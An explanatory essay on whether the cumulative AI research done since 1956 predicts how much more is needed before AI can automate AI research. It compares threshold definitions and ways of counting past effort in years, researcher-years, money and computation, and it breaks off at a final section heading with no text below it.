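# Does the AI research done so far predict how much more is needed before AI can do AI research?

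## What the claim says and why it matters

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. For most of the time since then, humans devised all the algorithms, wrote all the code and ran all the experiments. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and the leading companies aim to automate the rest of their research too. Forecasters want to know how much more research that will take, and one simple answer is about as much as has been done so far.

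Put in a sentence, this equal-effort claim is that reaching AI able to do AI research will take about as much further research and development as the whole field has done to date. Let E stand for cumulative effort, meaning all AI research and development up to a given date in some stated unit, such as researcher-years (one person's full-time research for a year). Let R stand for the effort still needed to reach the threshold, the level of ability at which AI counts as able to do AI research. The effort ratio is then

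k = R / E,

and the claim is that k is about 1. The share of the work already behind us is 1/(1 + k), so a k of 1 means half, a k of 3 means a quarter, and a k of one ninth means that nine tenths of the work is over.

The ratio of remaining to completed research, k, falls as the field approaches a fixed threshold. Suppose the field has done 100 units of research and the threshold is at 200. Today k is 1. After another 50 units it will be 50/150, or one third, and just short of the threshold it will be close to zero. The claim that k is 1 can therefore be true at only one moment. A forecaster who repeats the claim every year is instead using a general rule that after any amount of unsuccessful effort, one should expect to need about as much again. In the same example, this rule gives an estimate that is too low at 50 units (50 more, when 150 are needed) and too high at 150 units (150 more,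 when 50 are needed). It can still be a sensible rule for someone who does not know where the threshold is.

### Three readings of "about as much"

The plainest reading takes the claim as a best guess of how much research remains. If the field has done 100 units, it needs another 100, give or take a few dozen. This version is easy to refute, because it is wrong if AI crosses the threshold after 20 more units or still hasn't crossed it when the field has done 300. Evidence from before AI crosses the threshold also bears on the guess, but less clearly. For example, tests might show that AI systems already do nine tenths of the tasks in AI research, but the last tenth could take most of the remaining effort.

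A more cautious forecaster offers k = 1 only as a median, with wide uncertainty on both sides. They might give a one in four chance that the remaining work will take less than a third of the effort made so far, and a one in four chance that it will take more than three times that effort. No single outcome could refute this forecast, but a track record could. If people had applied the same rule to many earlier technical goals, and far more or far fewer than half of those goals had been reached by the time effort doubled, the rule would look badly calibrated. Direct measurement of how close AI has come would give the forecaster a better basis for prediction and so replace the median, which was still reasonable without that evidence.

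The claim can also be about order of magnitude, meaning that k is closer to 1 than to 0.1 or 10 on a logarithmic scale. That puts k between about 0.3 and 3, so a field that has done 100 units of research needs between 32 and 316 more. This range spans a factor of ten, but it would still count against the claim if AI could do AI research after only 10 more units, or still couldn't after 420 units in total.

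The order-of-magnitude version is a stronger claim than the median, though it may look like a modest fallback for anyone who doubts the exact figure. The cautious forecaster described above puts a quarter of the probability below one third and a quarter above 3, which leaves only about even odds that k lies within that range.

### Why count effort at all

The natural way to estimate how long the rest of a project will take is to list the remaining steps and estimate the time for each. For AI research, nobody has a list that others accept. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* makes a serious attempt at something similar. One of its two methods starts from the date when AI is expected to reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tests, and then estimates how long it will take to get from that system to one that can handle real tasks at the leading AI company. Any such list allows no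 time for gaps that nobody has thought of.

Its other method extends a trend in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. This method avoids the list but depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The evaluation organisation METR criticises a related forecasting model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) because a single parameter, which governs whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is AI that can do all the coding in AI research, but not necessarily choose what to research.

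By contrast, one can roughly count past inputs, such as researchers, publications and computer time, without any theory of what is missing. A rule that turns such a count into an estimate of the work remaining is therefore appealing, and the equal-effort claim is about the simplest such rule. It has no known author or standard published statement, and is best treated as a working assumption.

The closest known formal treatment is *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021). Davidson imagines a person isolated since 1956 who has received only yearly figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that the goal is still unmet, and asks what that person should believe about the coming years. He treats increments of input as failed trials, and deliberately leaves out any judgement about which steps remain or what percentage of the way the field has come. *Grokking semi-informative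 priors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the starting assumption as being that we know almost nothing about the details of AI development.

Davidson's target, however, was artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that matches the best human at nearly every kind of mental work and costs no more than paying a person to do it. Automating AI research is a narrower goal that AI might reach well before then, so his probabilities do not apply to it without adjustment. He also concedes that his framework is insensitive to small changes in the definition of the goal, since its inputs rest on loose judgements about how hard ambitious projects tend to be. The equal-effort claim has the same weakness in a cruder form, because the count of past effort is the same whichever goal one chooses.

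### Computation, software and accumulated effort

Developers train modern AI systems by having a computer adjust a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a large body of data or tasks. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. More training computation generally yields a more capable model, as do better algorithms, the procedures by which the model learns and runs. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the research group Forethought uses "software" to mean all improvements that need no extra computing hardware, including better training algorithms, synthetic data (training material that AI produces), and better use of computation when the model is answering.

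Software efficiency measures those improvements by how much capability a fixed amount of computation yields, relative to a base year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a given capability needs a third as much computation each year. Software efficiency then triples annually, and a model that took 900 units of computation to train would take 100 units two years later. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by software efficiency, so a developer with twice the computation and three times the software efficiency of the base year has six times the effective compute.

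Effective compute is a poor unit for research effort because it measures the resources a developer can use, and software research is one of the things that raise it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the growth of effective compute in AI development at roughly tenfold a year, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. An effort ratio of 1 in that unit would mean one more doubling, putting the threshold less than four months off. Davidson's later report on takeoff speeds, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates the distances forecasters have in mind when they do use effective compute. His best guess was that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much of it (about thirteen doublings) as training AI able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by economic value.

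Research effort can mean the yearly flow, which is the amount of research that people and machines do in a given year, or the accumulated total, which is the sum of all the yearly flows so far. The equal-effort claim is about the total. Cunningham and colleagues build the flow out of human researchers, computation for experiments, and computation for running AI systems that do research. They measure the flow's growth as the average growth of those inputs, each weighted by its share of spending.

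How long the total takes to double depends on how the flow changes. If the flow had stayed constant since 1956, doubling the total from today would take another seventy years. If the flow has long grown by a steady percentage and continues to, the total doubles as fast as the flow does. Davidson's projections assume that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036. At that rate, both the flow and the total double in under seven years, and half of all the AI research ever done dates from the past seven, so "seventy years of trying" is misleading as a description of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of much faster growth at the leading companies, whose total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

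### Why this threshold

Forecasters single out AI research, rather than truck driving or contract drafting, because AI that can do research changes who supplies the research effort. More research mostly requires more trained people until AI can do it, when a developer can turn computation into research directly and use the results to make the next round cheaper or better.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Software matters most in the short run because a developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. In the economic model presented in *Efficiency vs Capability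 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), efficiency gains have the same effect as population growth in models of human research, because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. Capability gains alone spread those chips over a wider range of tasks and cannot sustain an acceleration.

Once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort could grow enormously, even on cautious assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches a conservative scenario in which training runs can grow no further after that point, no software feedback loop takes hold, and other improvements slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade, or roughly ten-million-fold in all. Whether progress would speed up to match is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that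 two years might soon bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 did, even supposing AI that outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The equal-effort claim covers only the effort needed to reach the threshold, so it bears on when AI might get there but not on how much progress would speed up afterwards.

Research work is also shifting from people to AI gradually. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. AI will therefore do some of the remaining work. If 100 researcher-years of work remained and AI did 40 of them, people would have to do only 60, so a forecaster who counts only human labour would get a different k from one who counts all research.

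### What the claim leaves open

The claim first needs a threshold for when AI can do AI research. METR distinguishes an automated coder from a superhuman AI researcher, and the coder could take a small fraction of the effort needed for the researcher. An effort ratio of 1 cannot be right for both thresholds unless AI reaches them close together.

The unit of measurement matters as much. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that the output of patents and publications doubles about every ten years, and computing resources about every two. If these trends continue, "as much again" is about ten years away measured in publications and about two years away measured in computation. AI cannot cross the same threshold on both dates, so a forecaster who claims that k = 1 has to specify the unit.

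The research already done doesn't determine how much is left, but it is evidence for a forecaster who doesn't know how hard the problem is. A long run of failure suggests that the problem is hard, and the length of the run gives some idea of how hard. There is reason to expect the remaining research to take more effort than that. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that research tends to get harder as the easy results run out, and cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. It also suggests that help from AI may outweigh this effect.

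Direct evidence of AI's progress may make it unnecessary to predict from past research effort. Davidson says a weakness of his framework is that it excludes evidence about how close AI is and how fast it is approaching, which some people consider the most important evidence. METR's forecast of 99% automation of AI research around 2032 starts from measures of how much AI already speeds up researchers, and doesn't use a count of past effort. But the direct evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues consider full automation within a few years a serious possibility, but they also note that GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people complete in hours or days.

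## What counts as AI that can do AI research

Debugging is only one of the jobs in AI research, and an AI system can be good at some and poor at others. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the work into experiment selection (thinking of experiments, deciding which to run and working out what the results imply) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring them).

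Dividing research into five parts makes it easier to compare definitions. First, a researcher chooses one question out of dozens, such as whether a model learns faster when it sees easy training examples before hard ones. Second, she designs an experiment, such as training two small models that differ only in the order of their examples. Third, she writes the code. Fourth, she runs it and fixes any problems, such as a bug that stops one model from learning. Finally, she interprets the result, judging whether a 2% improvement is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger.

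Official job descriptions are too vague to define what AI research involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* criticises the standard American catalogue of occupations for listing tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's replacement lists more than 60 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the six main phases of Epoch's list, which are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

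The parts also overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that a realistic picture of research would be fractal, with small loops of idea, code and test inside the large one. A programmer who decides which of three fixes to try first is choosing a very small experiment. Ability can be uneven even within implementation. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running trained models.

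### The candidate thresholds

The lowest threshold in common use is that AI writes most of the code, and Anthropic's figure of over 80% already meets it. This share is weak evidence that full automation is on the way, though *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers take AI's growing role in company research as evidence of that. If programmers write 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 lines of minor scripts that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 80%, but the programmers have as much work as before. A comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) relays an estimate that AI already wrote over 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, and that most of this code had low value.

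OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate and no limit on how much a person may help. People still choose the questions and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. This is a different test because it compares the system with a beginner, while OpenAI's definition refers to work that would occupy a skilled researcher.

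Matching human engineers at AI programming is harder, because it includes poorly defined tasks. In AI 2027's version of this threshold, which ignores speed and cost, the system must do the current work of all the human programmers at a leading AI company as well overall as they do together. Its forecasters expect a system to master projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests before it can work from a vague description of what the project should deliver.

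The AI Futures Project, which several of the same forecasters run, adds a limit on computing power to its definition of an automated coder. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines an automated coder as a system that could replace all the human coders at a present-day AI company, using 5% of the company's computing power, and do the work as fast as those coders would without AI. A company whose coders already work faster with AI could therefore slow down after replacing them with such a system.

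AI 2027's earlier "superhuman coder" is much stricter. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents (copies of the system working independently) as it has human research engineers. The agents must on average complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, across every researcher's area of expertise. The definition explicitly excludes coming up with ideas and setting priorities, although two of the forecasters expect the first such system to be at least as good at those as the median researcher at a leading company.

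In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, longtime AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines three thresholds by how removing humans or AI systems would affect progress. AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress without humans, however slowly. It reaches parity, called research parity in the field of AI research, when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would speed progress up. Cotra had earlier defined full automation as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity.

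The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and AI systems make each other more productive. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year, and would make 50 without its AI systems and 20 without its people. It is short of parity, because losing the people would reduce progress by 80 units and losing the AI would reduce it by 50. If those figures later become 30 without AI and 40 without people, the company has passed parity, even though losing all its people would still cut its progress by more than half. Parity also requires AI to be at least passable at every essential part of the work. If AI could not interpret results at all, progress would stop once the people left, and losing the AI could not reduce progress by more than that.

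Whether a company has reached parity depends on what counts as removing its AI. Companies use existing models to generate training data and to grade new models' answers. If removing the AI meant giving up those uses too, a company's current training methods might not work at all, and it could reach parity while its AI was still a poor researcher. Counting only work that employees would otherwise do avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what employees would otherwise have done.

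Thomas Kwa's model for METR instead measures the share of AI research tasks that are automated. Kwa assumes that this share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so he forecasts when it will pass 99%. He also assumes that automated tasks take almost no time and that people divide their time among the remaining tasks. At 99%, the human workforce is then as productive as one a hundred times its size. Research output rises far less because it also depends on computing power. If computing power is fixed, Kwa's ranges for the contribution of labour imply that output grows by a factor of about 1.6 to 5. In the model, Kwa doesn't specify which tasks make up the last 1% or treat research judgement as a separate skill.

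The AI Futures Project's next threshold after the automated coder is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* requires its research taste to match that of a company where every researcher is as skilled as the best one. Research taste is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a stricter version that also had to work 30 times as fast as the best researcher, with 30 times as many agents.

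In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark uses the threshold of AI research with no human involvement, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because Clark sets no minimum speed and expects someone to demonstrate it on a smaller model before anyone manages it with a leading one. A system that took ten years to build a slightly better successor would arguably qualify. In Cotra's terms, that would be adequacy and might fall well short of parity.

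The table shows what each threshold requires of the AI system itself.

| Threshold | Choosing questions and designing experiments | Writing code, running and debugging | Interpreting results | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the code | Not required | Most code by volume | Not required | No condition |
| Research intern | People set the direction | Well-defined tasks | Within the assigned task | No condition |
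| Matching human engineers | Not required | All programming, at the staff's combined standard | Not required | No condition |
| Automated coder | Not required | All programming | Not required | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman coder | Not required | All coding tasks, compared with the best engineer | Not required | 5% of computing power, 30 times the agents and speed |
| Research parity | At least passable | At least passable | At least passable | Whatever the company can afford to run |
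| 99% automation | Part of the total, not counted separately | Part of the total | Part of the total | Automated tasks take almost no time |
| Superhuman AI researcher | As good as the best researcher | All of it | As good as the best researcher | 30 times the agents and speed in the 2025 version |
| Builds its own successor | Good enough to finish | Good enough to finish | Good enough to finish | No condition |

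### Four hard cases

A system that writes flawless code but picks poor experiments could be an automated coder or even a superhuman coder, since neither definition covers the choice of experiments. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calculates research effort by multiplying research taste by the rate at which a company runs experiments. If the system's experiments are worth half as much as the ones human researchers would choose, it needs twice as many to make the same progress. A company that fired its researchers and ran the same number of experiments would lose half its research effort, which is probably too much to meet Cotra's definition of full automation. It might still have passed parity, if losing its AI programmers would reduce its research effort even more.

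A system that matches the average engineer but not the best one fails the superhuman coder test, however cheap it is. It could still qualify as an automated coder if the company can make up for lower skill by running more copies. The same model assumes that extra copies only partly make up for lower skill, because programmers working in parallel get in each other's way. In the model, it takes about four times as much parallel labour to get the effect of working twice as fast. The model also assumes that plenty of labour on easy tasks does little to make up for a shortage on hard ones, so running more copies won't help if none of them can write an essential piece of code.

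Current AI is close to being a system that succeeds only where results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes how Ryan Greenblatt had AI agents do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large programming projects. The agents made frequent mistakes, but these were rarely fatal because the agents could write tests, run their program against them, fix what failed and repeat. When Greenblatt asked the agents to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised, they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They struggled to find good ideas and to decide which to pursue.

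Greenblatt thinks most research at AI companies resembles that last task more than the programming projects. Checking a result often requires paying for a large training run, and many experiments need judgement to set up or interpret. The easily checked work includes building internal tools and coding an experiment from a precise specification. A system limited to this work could write most of a company's code and might pass as a research intern, but couldn't replace the company's whole coding staff, who also have to make sense of vague requests.

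Finally, a system might be able to do everything but cost too much to run widely. Suppose each copy uses 1% of a company's computing power. The automated coder's definition allows 5%, enough to run five copies, which could hardly replace hundreds of programmers. The same system could still meet Clark's definition by building one successor at enormous expense. This difference matters a lot to forecasters because research effort takes off only when a company can run many copies.

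### Is programming ability nearly enough?

Clark argues most directly that AI may be able to automate its own development without inventing radical new ideas, which he doubts it can do yet. He compares AI research to building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. In his account, the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, scale it up, see what breaks, find an engineering fix and scale it again. Radical ideas such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, are rare. Much of the other work is running variations on earlier experiments, and a machine can search through those variations.

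Greenblatt lends this some support, although he stresses how poor AI judgement is. In Redwood Research's post, he says that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a great deal. In his own projects, he often made up for the agents' bad choices by having them work more thoroughly. This meant more low-value work, which is a reasonable trade where labour is cheap.

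Coding and research judgement may also be a single skill at different scales. Planning a large program is much like planning a series of experiments, since both involve deciding what to do first and when to abandon an approach. According to METR, Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher or very close to one. They point out that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate, and that a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge.

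Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. They estimate that overall progress in AI software would become only about 5 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. Once code takes almost no time to write, progress is limited by computing power for experiments and the judgement to use it well. Running more experiments can't make up for poor judgement if each one ties up a large share of the company's computers.

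Judgement may also be harder to train. A computer can check code by running tests, and developers can use the results as a training signal. It takes longer to tell whether research has made an important contribution. Redwood Research's post says that taste is improving substantially more slowly than AI's general ability to carry out long tasks, and that it doesn't currently transfer well between domains. To use expensive experiments more efficiently than the top human experts, an AI would need taste at least as good as theirs, which Greenblatt thinks is at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

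Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long a fixed number of human researchers, with fixed hardware and no help from AI, would take to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap between the two. If there is one, their median is 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. In the easier cases, developers only need new training environments that teach the missing skills. But they give a 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, for example because a researcher has to learn from very little data and current methods can't. These figures are judgements, and nobody has measured the gap directly.

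Some of the disagreement comes from using different thresholds. Clark accepts that uncreative systems would improve themselves more slowly than creative ones, so his argument supports the claim that good engineering might be enough for AI to build a successor without people. It gives much less support to the claim that good engineering would match the best human researchers. The evidence suggests that judgement is a separate bottleneck for that threshold, since Greenblatt's agents did months of programming and then struggled to choose between ideas.

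### One ratio for each threshold

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that systems able to solve the hardest intellectual problems seem "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". If that means 80% of the total effort, the remaining effort is a quarter of the effort so far, so k is 0.25. But "AI researcher" could mean anything from a supervised assistant to a system that makes human researchers obsolete. If OpenAI's announcement is right, k is already zero for the research intern. Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

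Suppose the field has done 100 units of research, and needs 20 more to reach the automated coder and 150 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher. Then k is 0.2 for the coder and 1.5 for the researcher. Some level of ability between them will probably take exactly 100 more units. If a forecaster says only that k is about 1 for "AI that can do AI research", the claim is neither true nor false until they name a threshold, and they could choose that level afterwards and claim to have been right.

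## How past research effort is counted

A forecaster who has named a threshold still needs an estimate of past effort. Nobody has kept a running total, so any estimate depends on the unit and on what counts as AI research. Errors in the estimate carry over to the forecast. For example, someone who believes that k is 1 and overestimates past effort tenfold will also overestimate the remaining effort tenfold.

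### Calendar years

The easiest way to measure past research effort is in calendar years. The Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, 70 years before 2026, so if the remaining research takes as many years as the research so far, AI would be able to do AI research in 2096. Counting years accounts for the parts of research that extra people can't speed up, such as ideas that build on earlier ideas. But it ignores the size of the field, so 1957, when a few dozen people worked on AI, counts as much as 2025.

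The total also depends heavily on the start date. Davidson prefers 1956 but considers several others. The total up to 2026 is 81 years if the count starts in 1945, the date of the first digital computer. It is 26 years if the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable with the brain's became affordable (he takes this to mean a $1 billion machine that performs 10^15 operations a second). Starting in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols, gives 376 years. Starting in 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate their work, gives about 7,000.

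Davidson thinks an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. He weights each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress in France, and sets the average year from 1956 to 2020 at 1. The nearly 7,000 years before Dartmouth then count as 139 to 220 modern years. Years weighted this way roughly measure how much work people did rather than how much time passed.

### Researcher-years

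Counting researcher-years gives more weight to the years in which more people worked on AI. The pseudonymous forecaster niplav (2025) made a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from a few guesses, of the total number of researcher-years. niplav wanted to know how much effort people had put into looking for cleverer routes to intelligence than training ever larger networks.

The model starts with the 10 to 12 people who attended the Dartmouth workshop and multiplies by 4 to 5 to estimate that the field had roughly 40 to 60 researchers in 1956. In ordinary periods, the field grows by 8% to 15% a year. In the two "AI winters", 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993, the yearly change ranges from a 5% fall to a 10% rise. From 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) became popular, the field grows by 15% to 40% a year. Adding up the number of researchers in each year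 to 2025 gives between 150,000 and 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

A few model runs with very high growth pull the mean well above the typical case. Using the geometric midpoint of each range instead gives about 170,000 researchers in 2025 and a total of about 870,000 researcher-years, which is half the mean.

niplav gives no sources for the growth rates, and small differences in them compound. The model has 44 years of ordinary growth before 2012, which multiply the field by 30 at 8% a year and by almost 470 at 15%. The 13 years after 2012 multiply it by 6 at the low rate and by 79 at the high one. niplav wrote a first version by hand and had an AI tool expand it, and the resulting code contains a slip. It leaves out the second winter when calculating the years 1994 to 2011, then puts it back in 2012, so with middle values the field shrinks by a third in the very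 year the deep learning boom begins. Correcting this lowers the total by only about 4%. A more serious problem is that the meaning of "AI researcher" has changed since 1956, as niplav's notes concede.

An independent guess suggests that the result is the right order of magnitude. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the number of people doing AI software research worldwide at "perhaps hundreds of thousands", and adds that the vast majority of them don't work on improving the most capable systems. Both figures are rough guesses, so their agreement doesn't narrow the range much.

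Growth in the whole field is just as hard to measure. None of the sources Davidson reviewed tracked the number of AI researchers directly, so he relied on conference attendance and research papers, which suggested rates between 3% and 21% a year. His preferred 11% comes from the *AI Index 2019*, which found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by an average of 11.4% a year over two decades. That figure predates the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT, and counting papers leaves out research that companies don't publish.

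Better data exist for staff at the leading developers. Epoch AI lists 52 people at OpenAI in 2016. The Information later reported that, in one year, OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Both companies now employ thousands. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff numbers grew 2-fold a year at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli collects newer estimates of about 2.3-fold a year for OpenAI and 2.4-fold a year for AI companies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. To allow for error, he uses a range from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

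These rates are far above 11%, but they cover employees in general, not just researchers. Epoch AI found that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its staff database aims to count full-time permanent employees, which leaves out part-time contractors who produce training data. Epoch AI also warns that its Google figure covers only the main AI division, while its OpenAI figure includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may work elsewhere in the company.

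A few companies can also grow much faster than the field they hire from. When a university researcher moves to Anthropic, Anthropic's headcount rises without adding to the number of AI researchers in the world. A forecaster who applied the companies' growth rates to all AI research since 1956 would therefore underestimate how long that total takes to double.

### Money

Salaries, computers and data can all be measured in money, and spending is reasonably well documented for recent years. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* projected that OpenAI would spend more than $15 billion on cloud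 computing in 2025.

Much of that money pays for answering customers' questions, so it overstates spending on research. Dollar totals also miss changes in prices. If a company triples its spending on computing while the price of computing halves, it gets six times as much computation, but the dollar total only triples. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes subtracting the growth in input prices from the growth in research spending, but notes that no existing price index suits AI research, where computing gets rapidly cheaper and wages don't. The paper also reports finding no series of research spending over time.

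Their other measure, the spending-weighted average of input growth, requires knowing each input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share holds for all research and the rest is spent on computing, the weights are one third and two thirds. If staff also grow 2.4-fold a year and computing grows 3.3-fold, in line with the world's stock of AI chips, the weighted average on a logarithmic scale is about threefold growth a year. The real figure could be quite different, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets.

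### Computation

Davidson thought the ideal measure of computation would be the total used in AI research to date, but he chose the largest amount that anyone had used to develop a single system, because it is easier to measure and forecast. He started the count with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of about 10^11, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 operations for around $4.6 million. The largest training run had therefore doubled about 59 times.

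xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which adds another 11 doublings. In this unit, an effort ratio of 1 means a single further doubling after about 70 of them. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold.

The size of the largest training run reflects the scale of the best systems, which many researchers consider the main driver of progress. This measure ignores the number of runs, so ten runs of equal size count the same as one. It also leaves out most of the computation that researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs for released models, and the rest went into experiments and other training. Estimates for Chinese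 companies and the OLMo 3 models show similar proportions.

Total research computation would include all those experiments, but no public data series measures it. The nearest substitute is the world's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, slower than the 3.3-fold rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Chips are a loose guide to research because Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and those developers use part of theirs to serve customers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the developers spend running AI systems as research assistants.

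Researcher-years have no fixed equivalent in computation, but Davidson estimates a conversion rate. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, their total doubled about once in that time, so one doubling of research was worth about five and a half doublings of computation. At that rate, a forecaster who expects k to be 1 in researcher-years should expect it to be about 43 in training computation. Davidson treats the estimate as a weak starting point and tries values from one to ten doublings of computation per doubling of research.

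### What belongs in the total

The start date matters much less for researcher-years than for calendar years. Moving it from 1956 to 2012 reduces the calendar count from 70 years to 14, but with middle values in niplav's model, it reduces the number of researcher-years by only about an eighth.

Narrowing the field changes the count more. Much past AI research, such as the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s, contributed little to today's language models, so a forecaster might count only the work that led to them. The most extreme version would count only the leading companies. A company with 5,000 employees whose staff has long grown 2.3-fold a year has accumulated only about 6,000 staff-years in total. Several such companies together would have tens of thousands, compared with roughly a million researcher-years for the whole field.

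The wider count fits the equal-effort claim better. Researchers don't know which of their current projects are dead ends, just as researchers in the 1980s didn't know which line would succeed. The remaining effort will include failures, so the past total should include them too. Anyone who uses the narrow count has to apply it to the remaining work as well. Otherwise k compares successful past research with all future research.

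Hardware research poses a similar problem, because growth in computing power depends partly on chip designers. Leaving them out credits software researchers with gains that came from cheaper computation. But most chip research served other markets first, and including it would add a large, old and slowly growing body of work. For comparison, Davidson's benchmark for ordinary research is the effective number of researchers in the United States, which grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. A tidier solution is to count software researchers and computation separately, since the amount of computation already reflects what chip designers achieved.

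A headcount also treats all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that standard models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, which economists represent by raising research effort to a power between 0 and 1. If the power is 0.5, 100 researchers achieve as much as 10 would without duplication, and 10,000 achieve as much as 100. When staff grows 2.4-fold a year, effective effort then grows only about 1.5-fold a year, and its total takes 19 months to double instead of nine or ten. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but any duplication means that raw headcounts exaggerate how much research was added in recent years, when there were more researchers.

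### Does work done by AI count?

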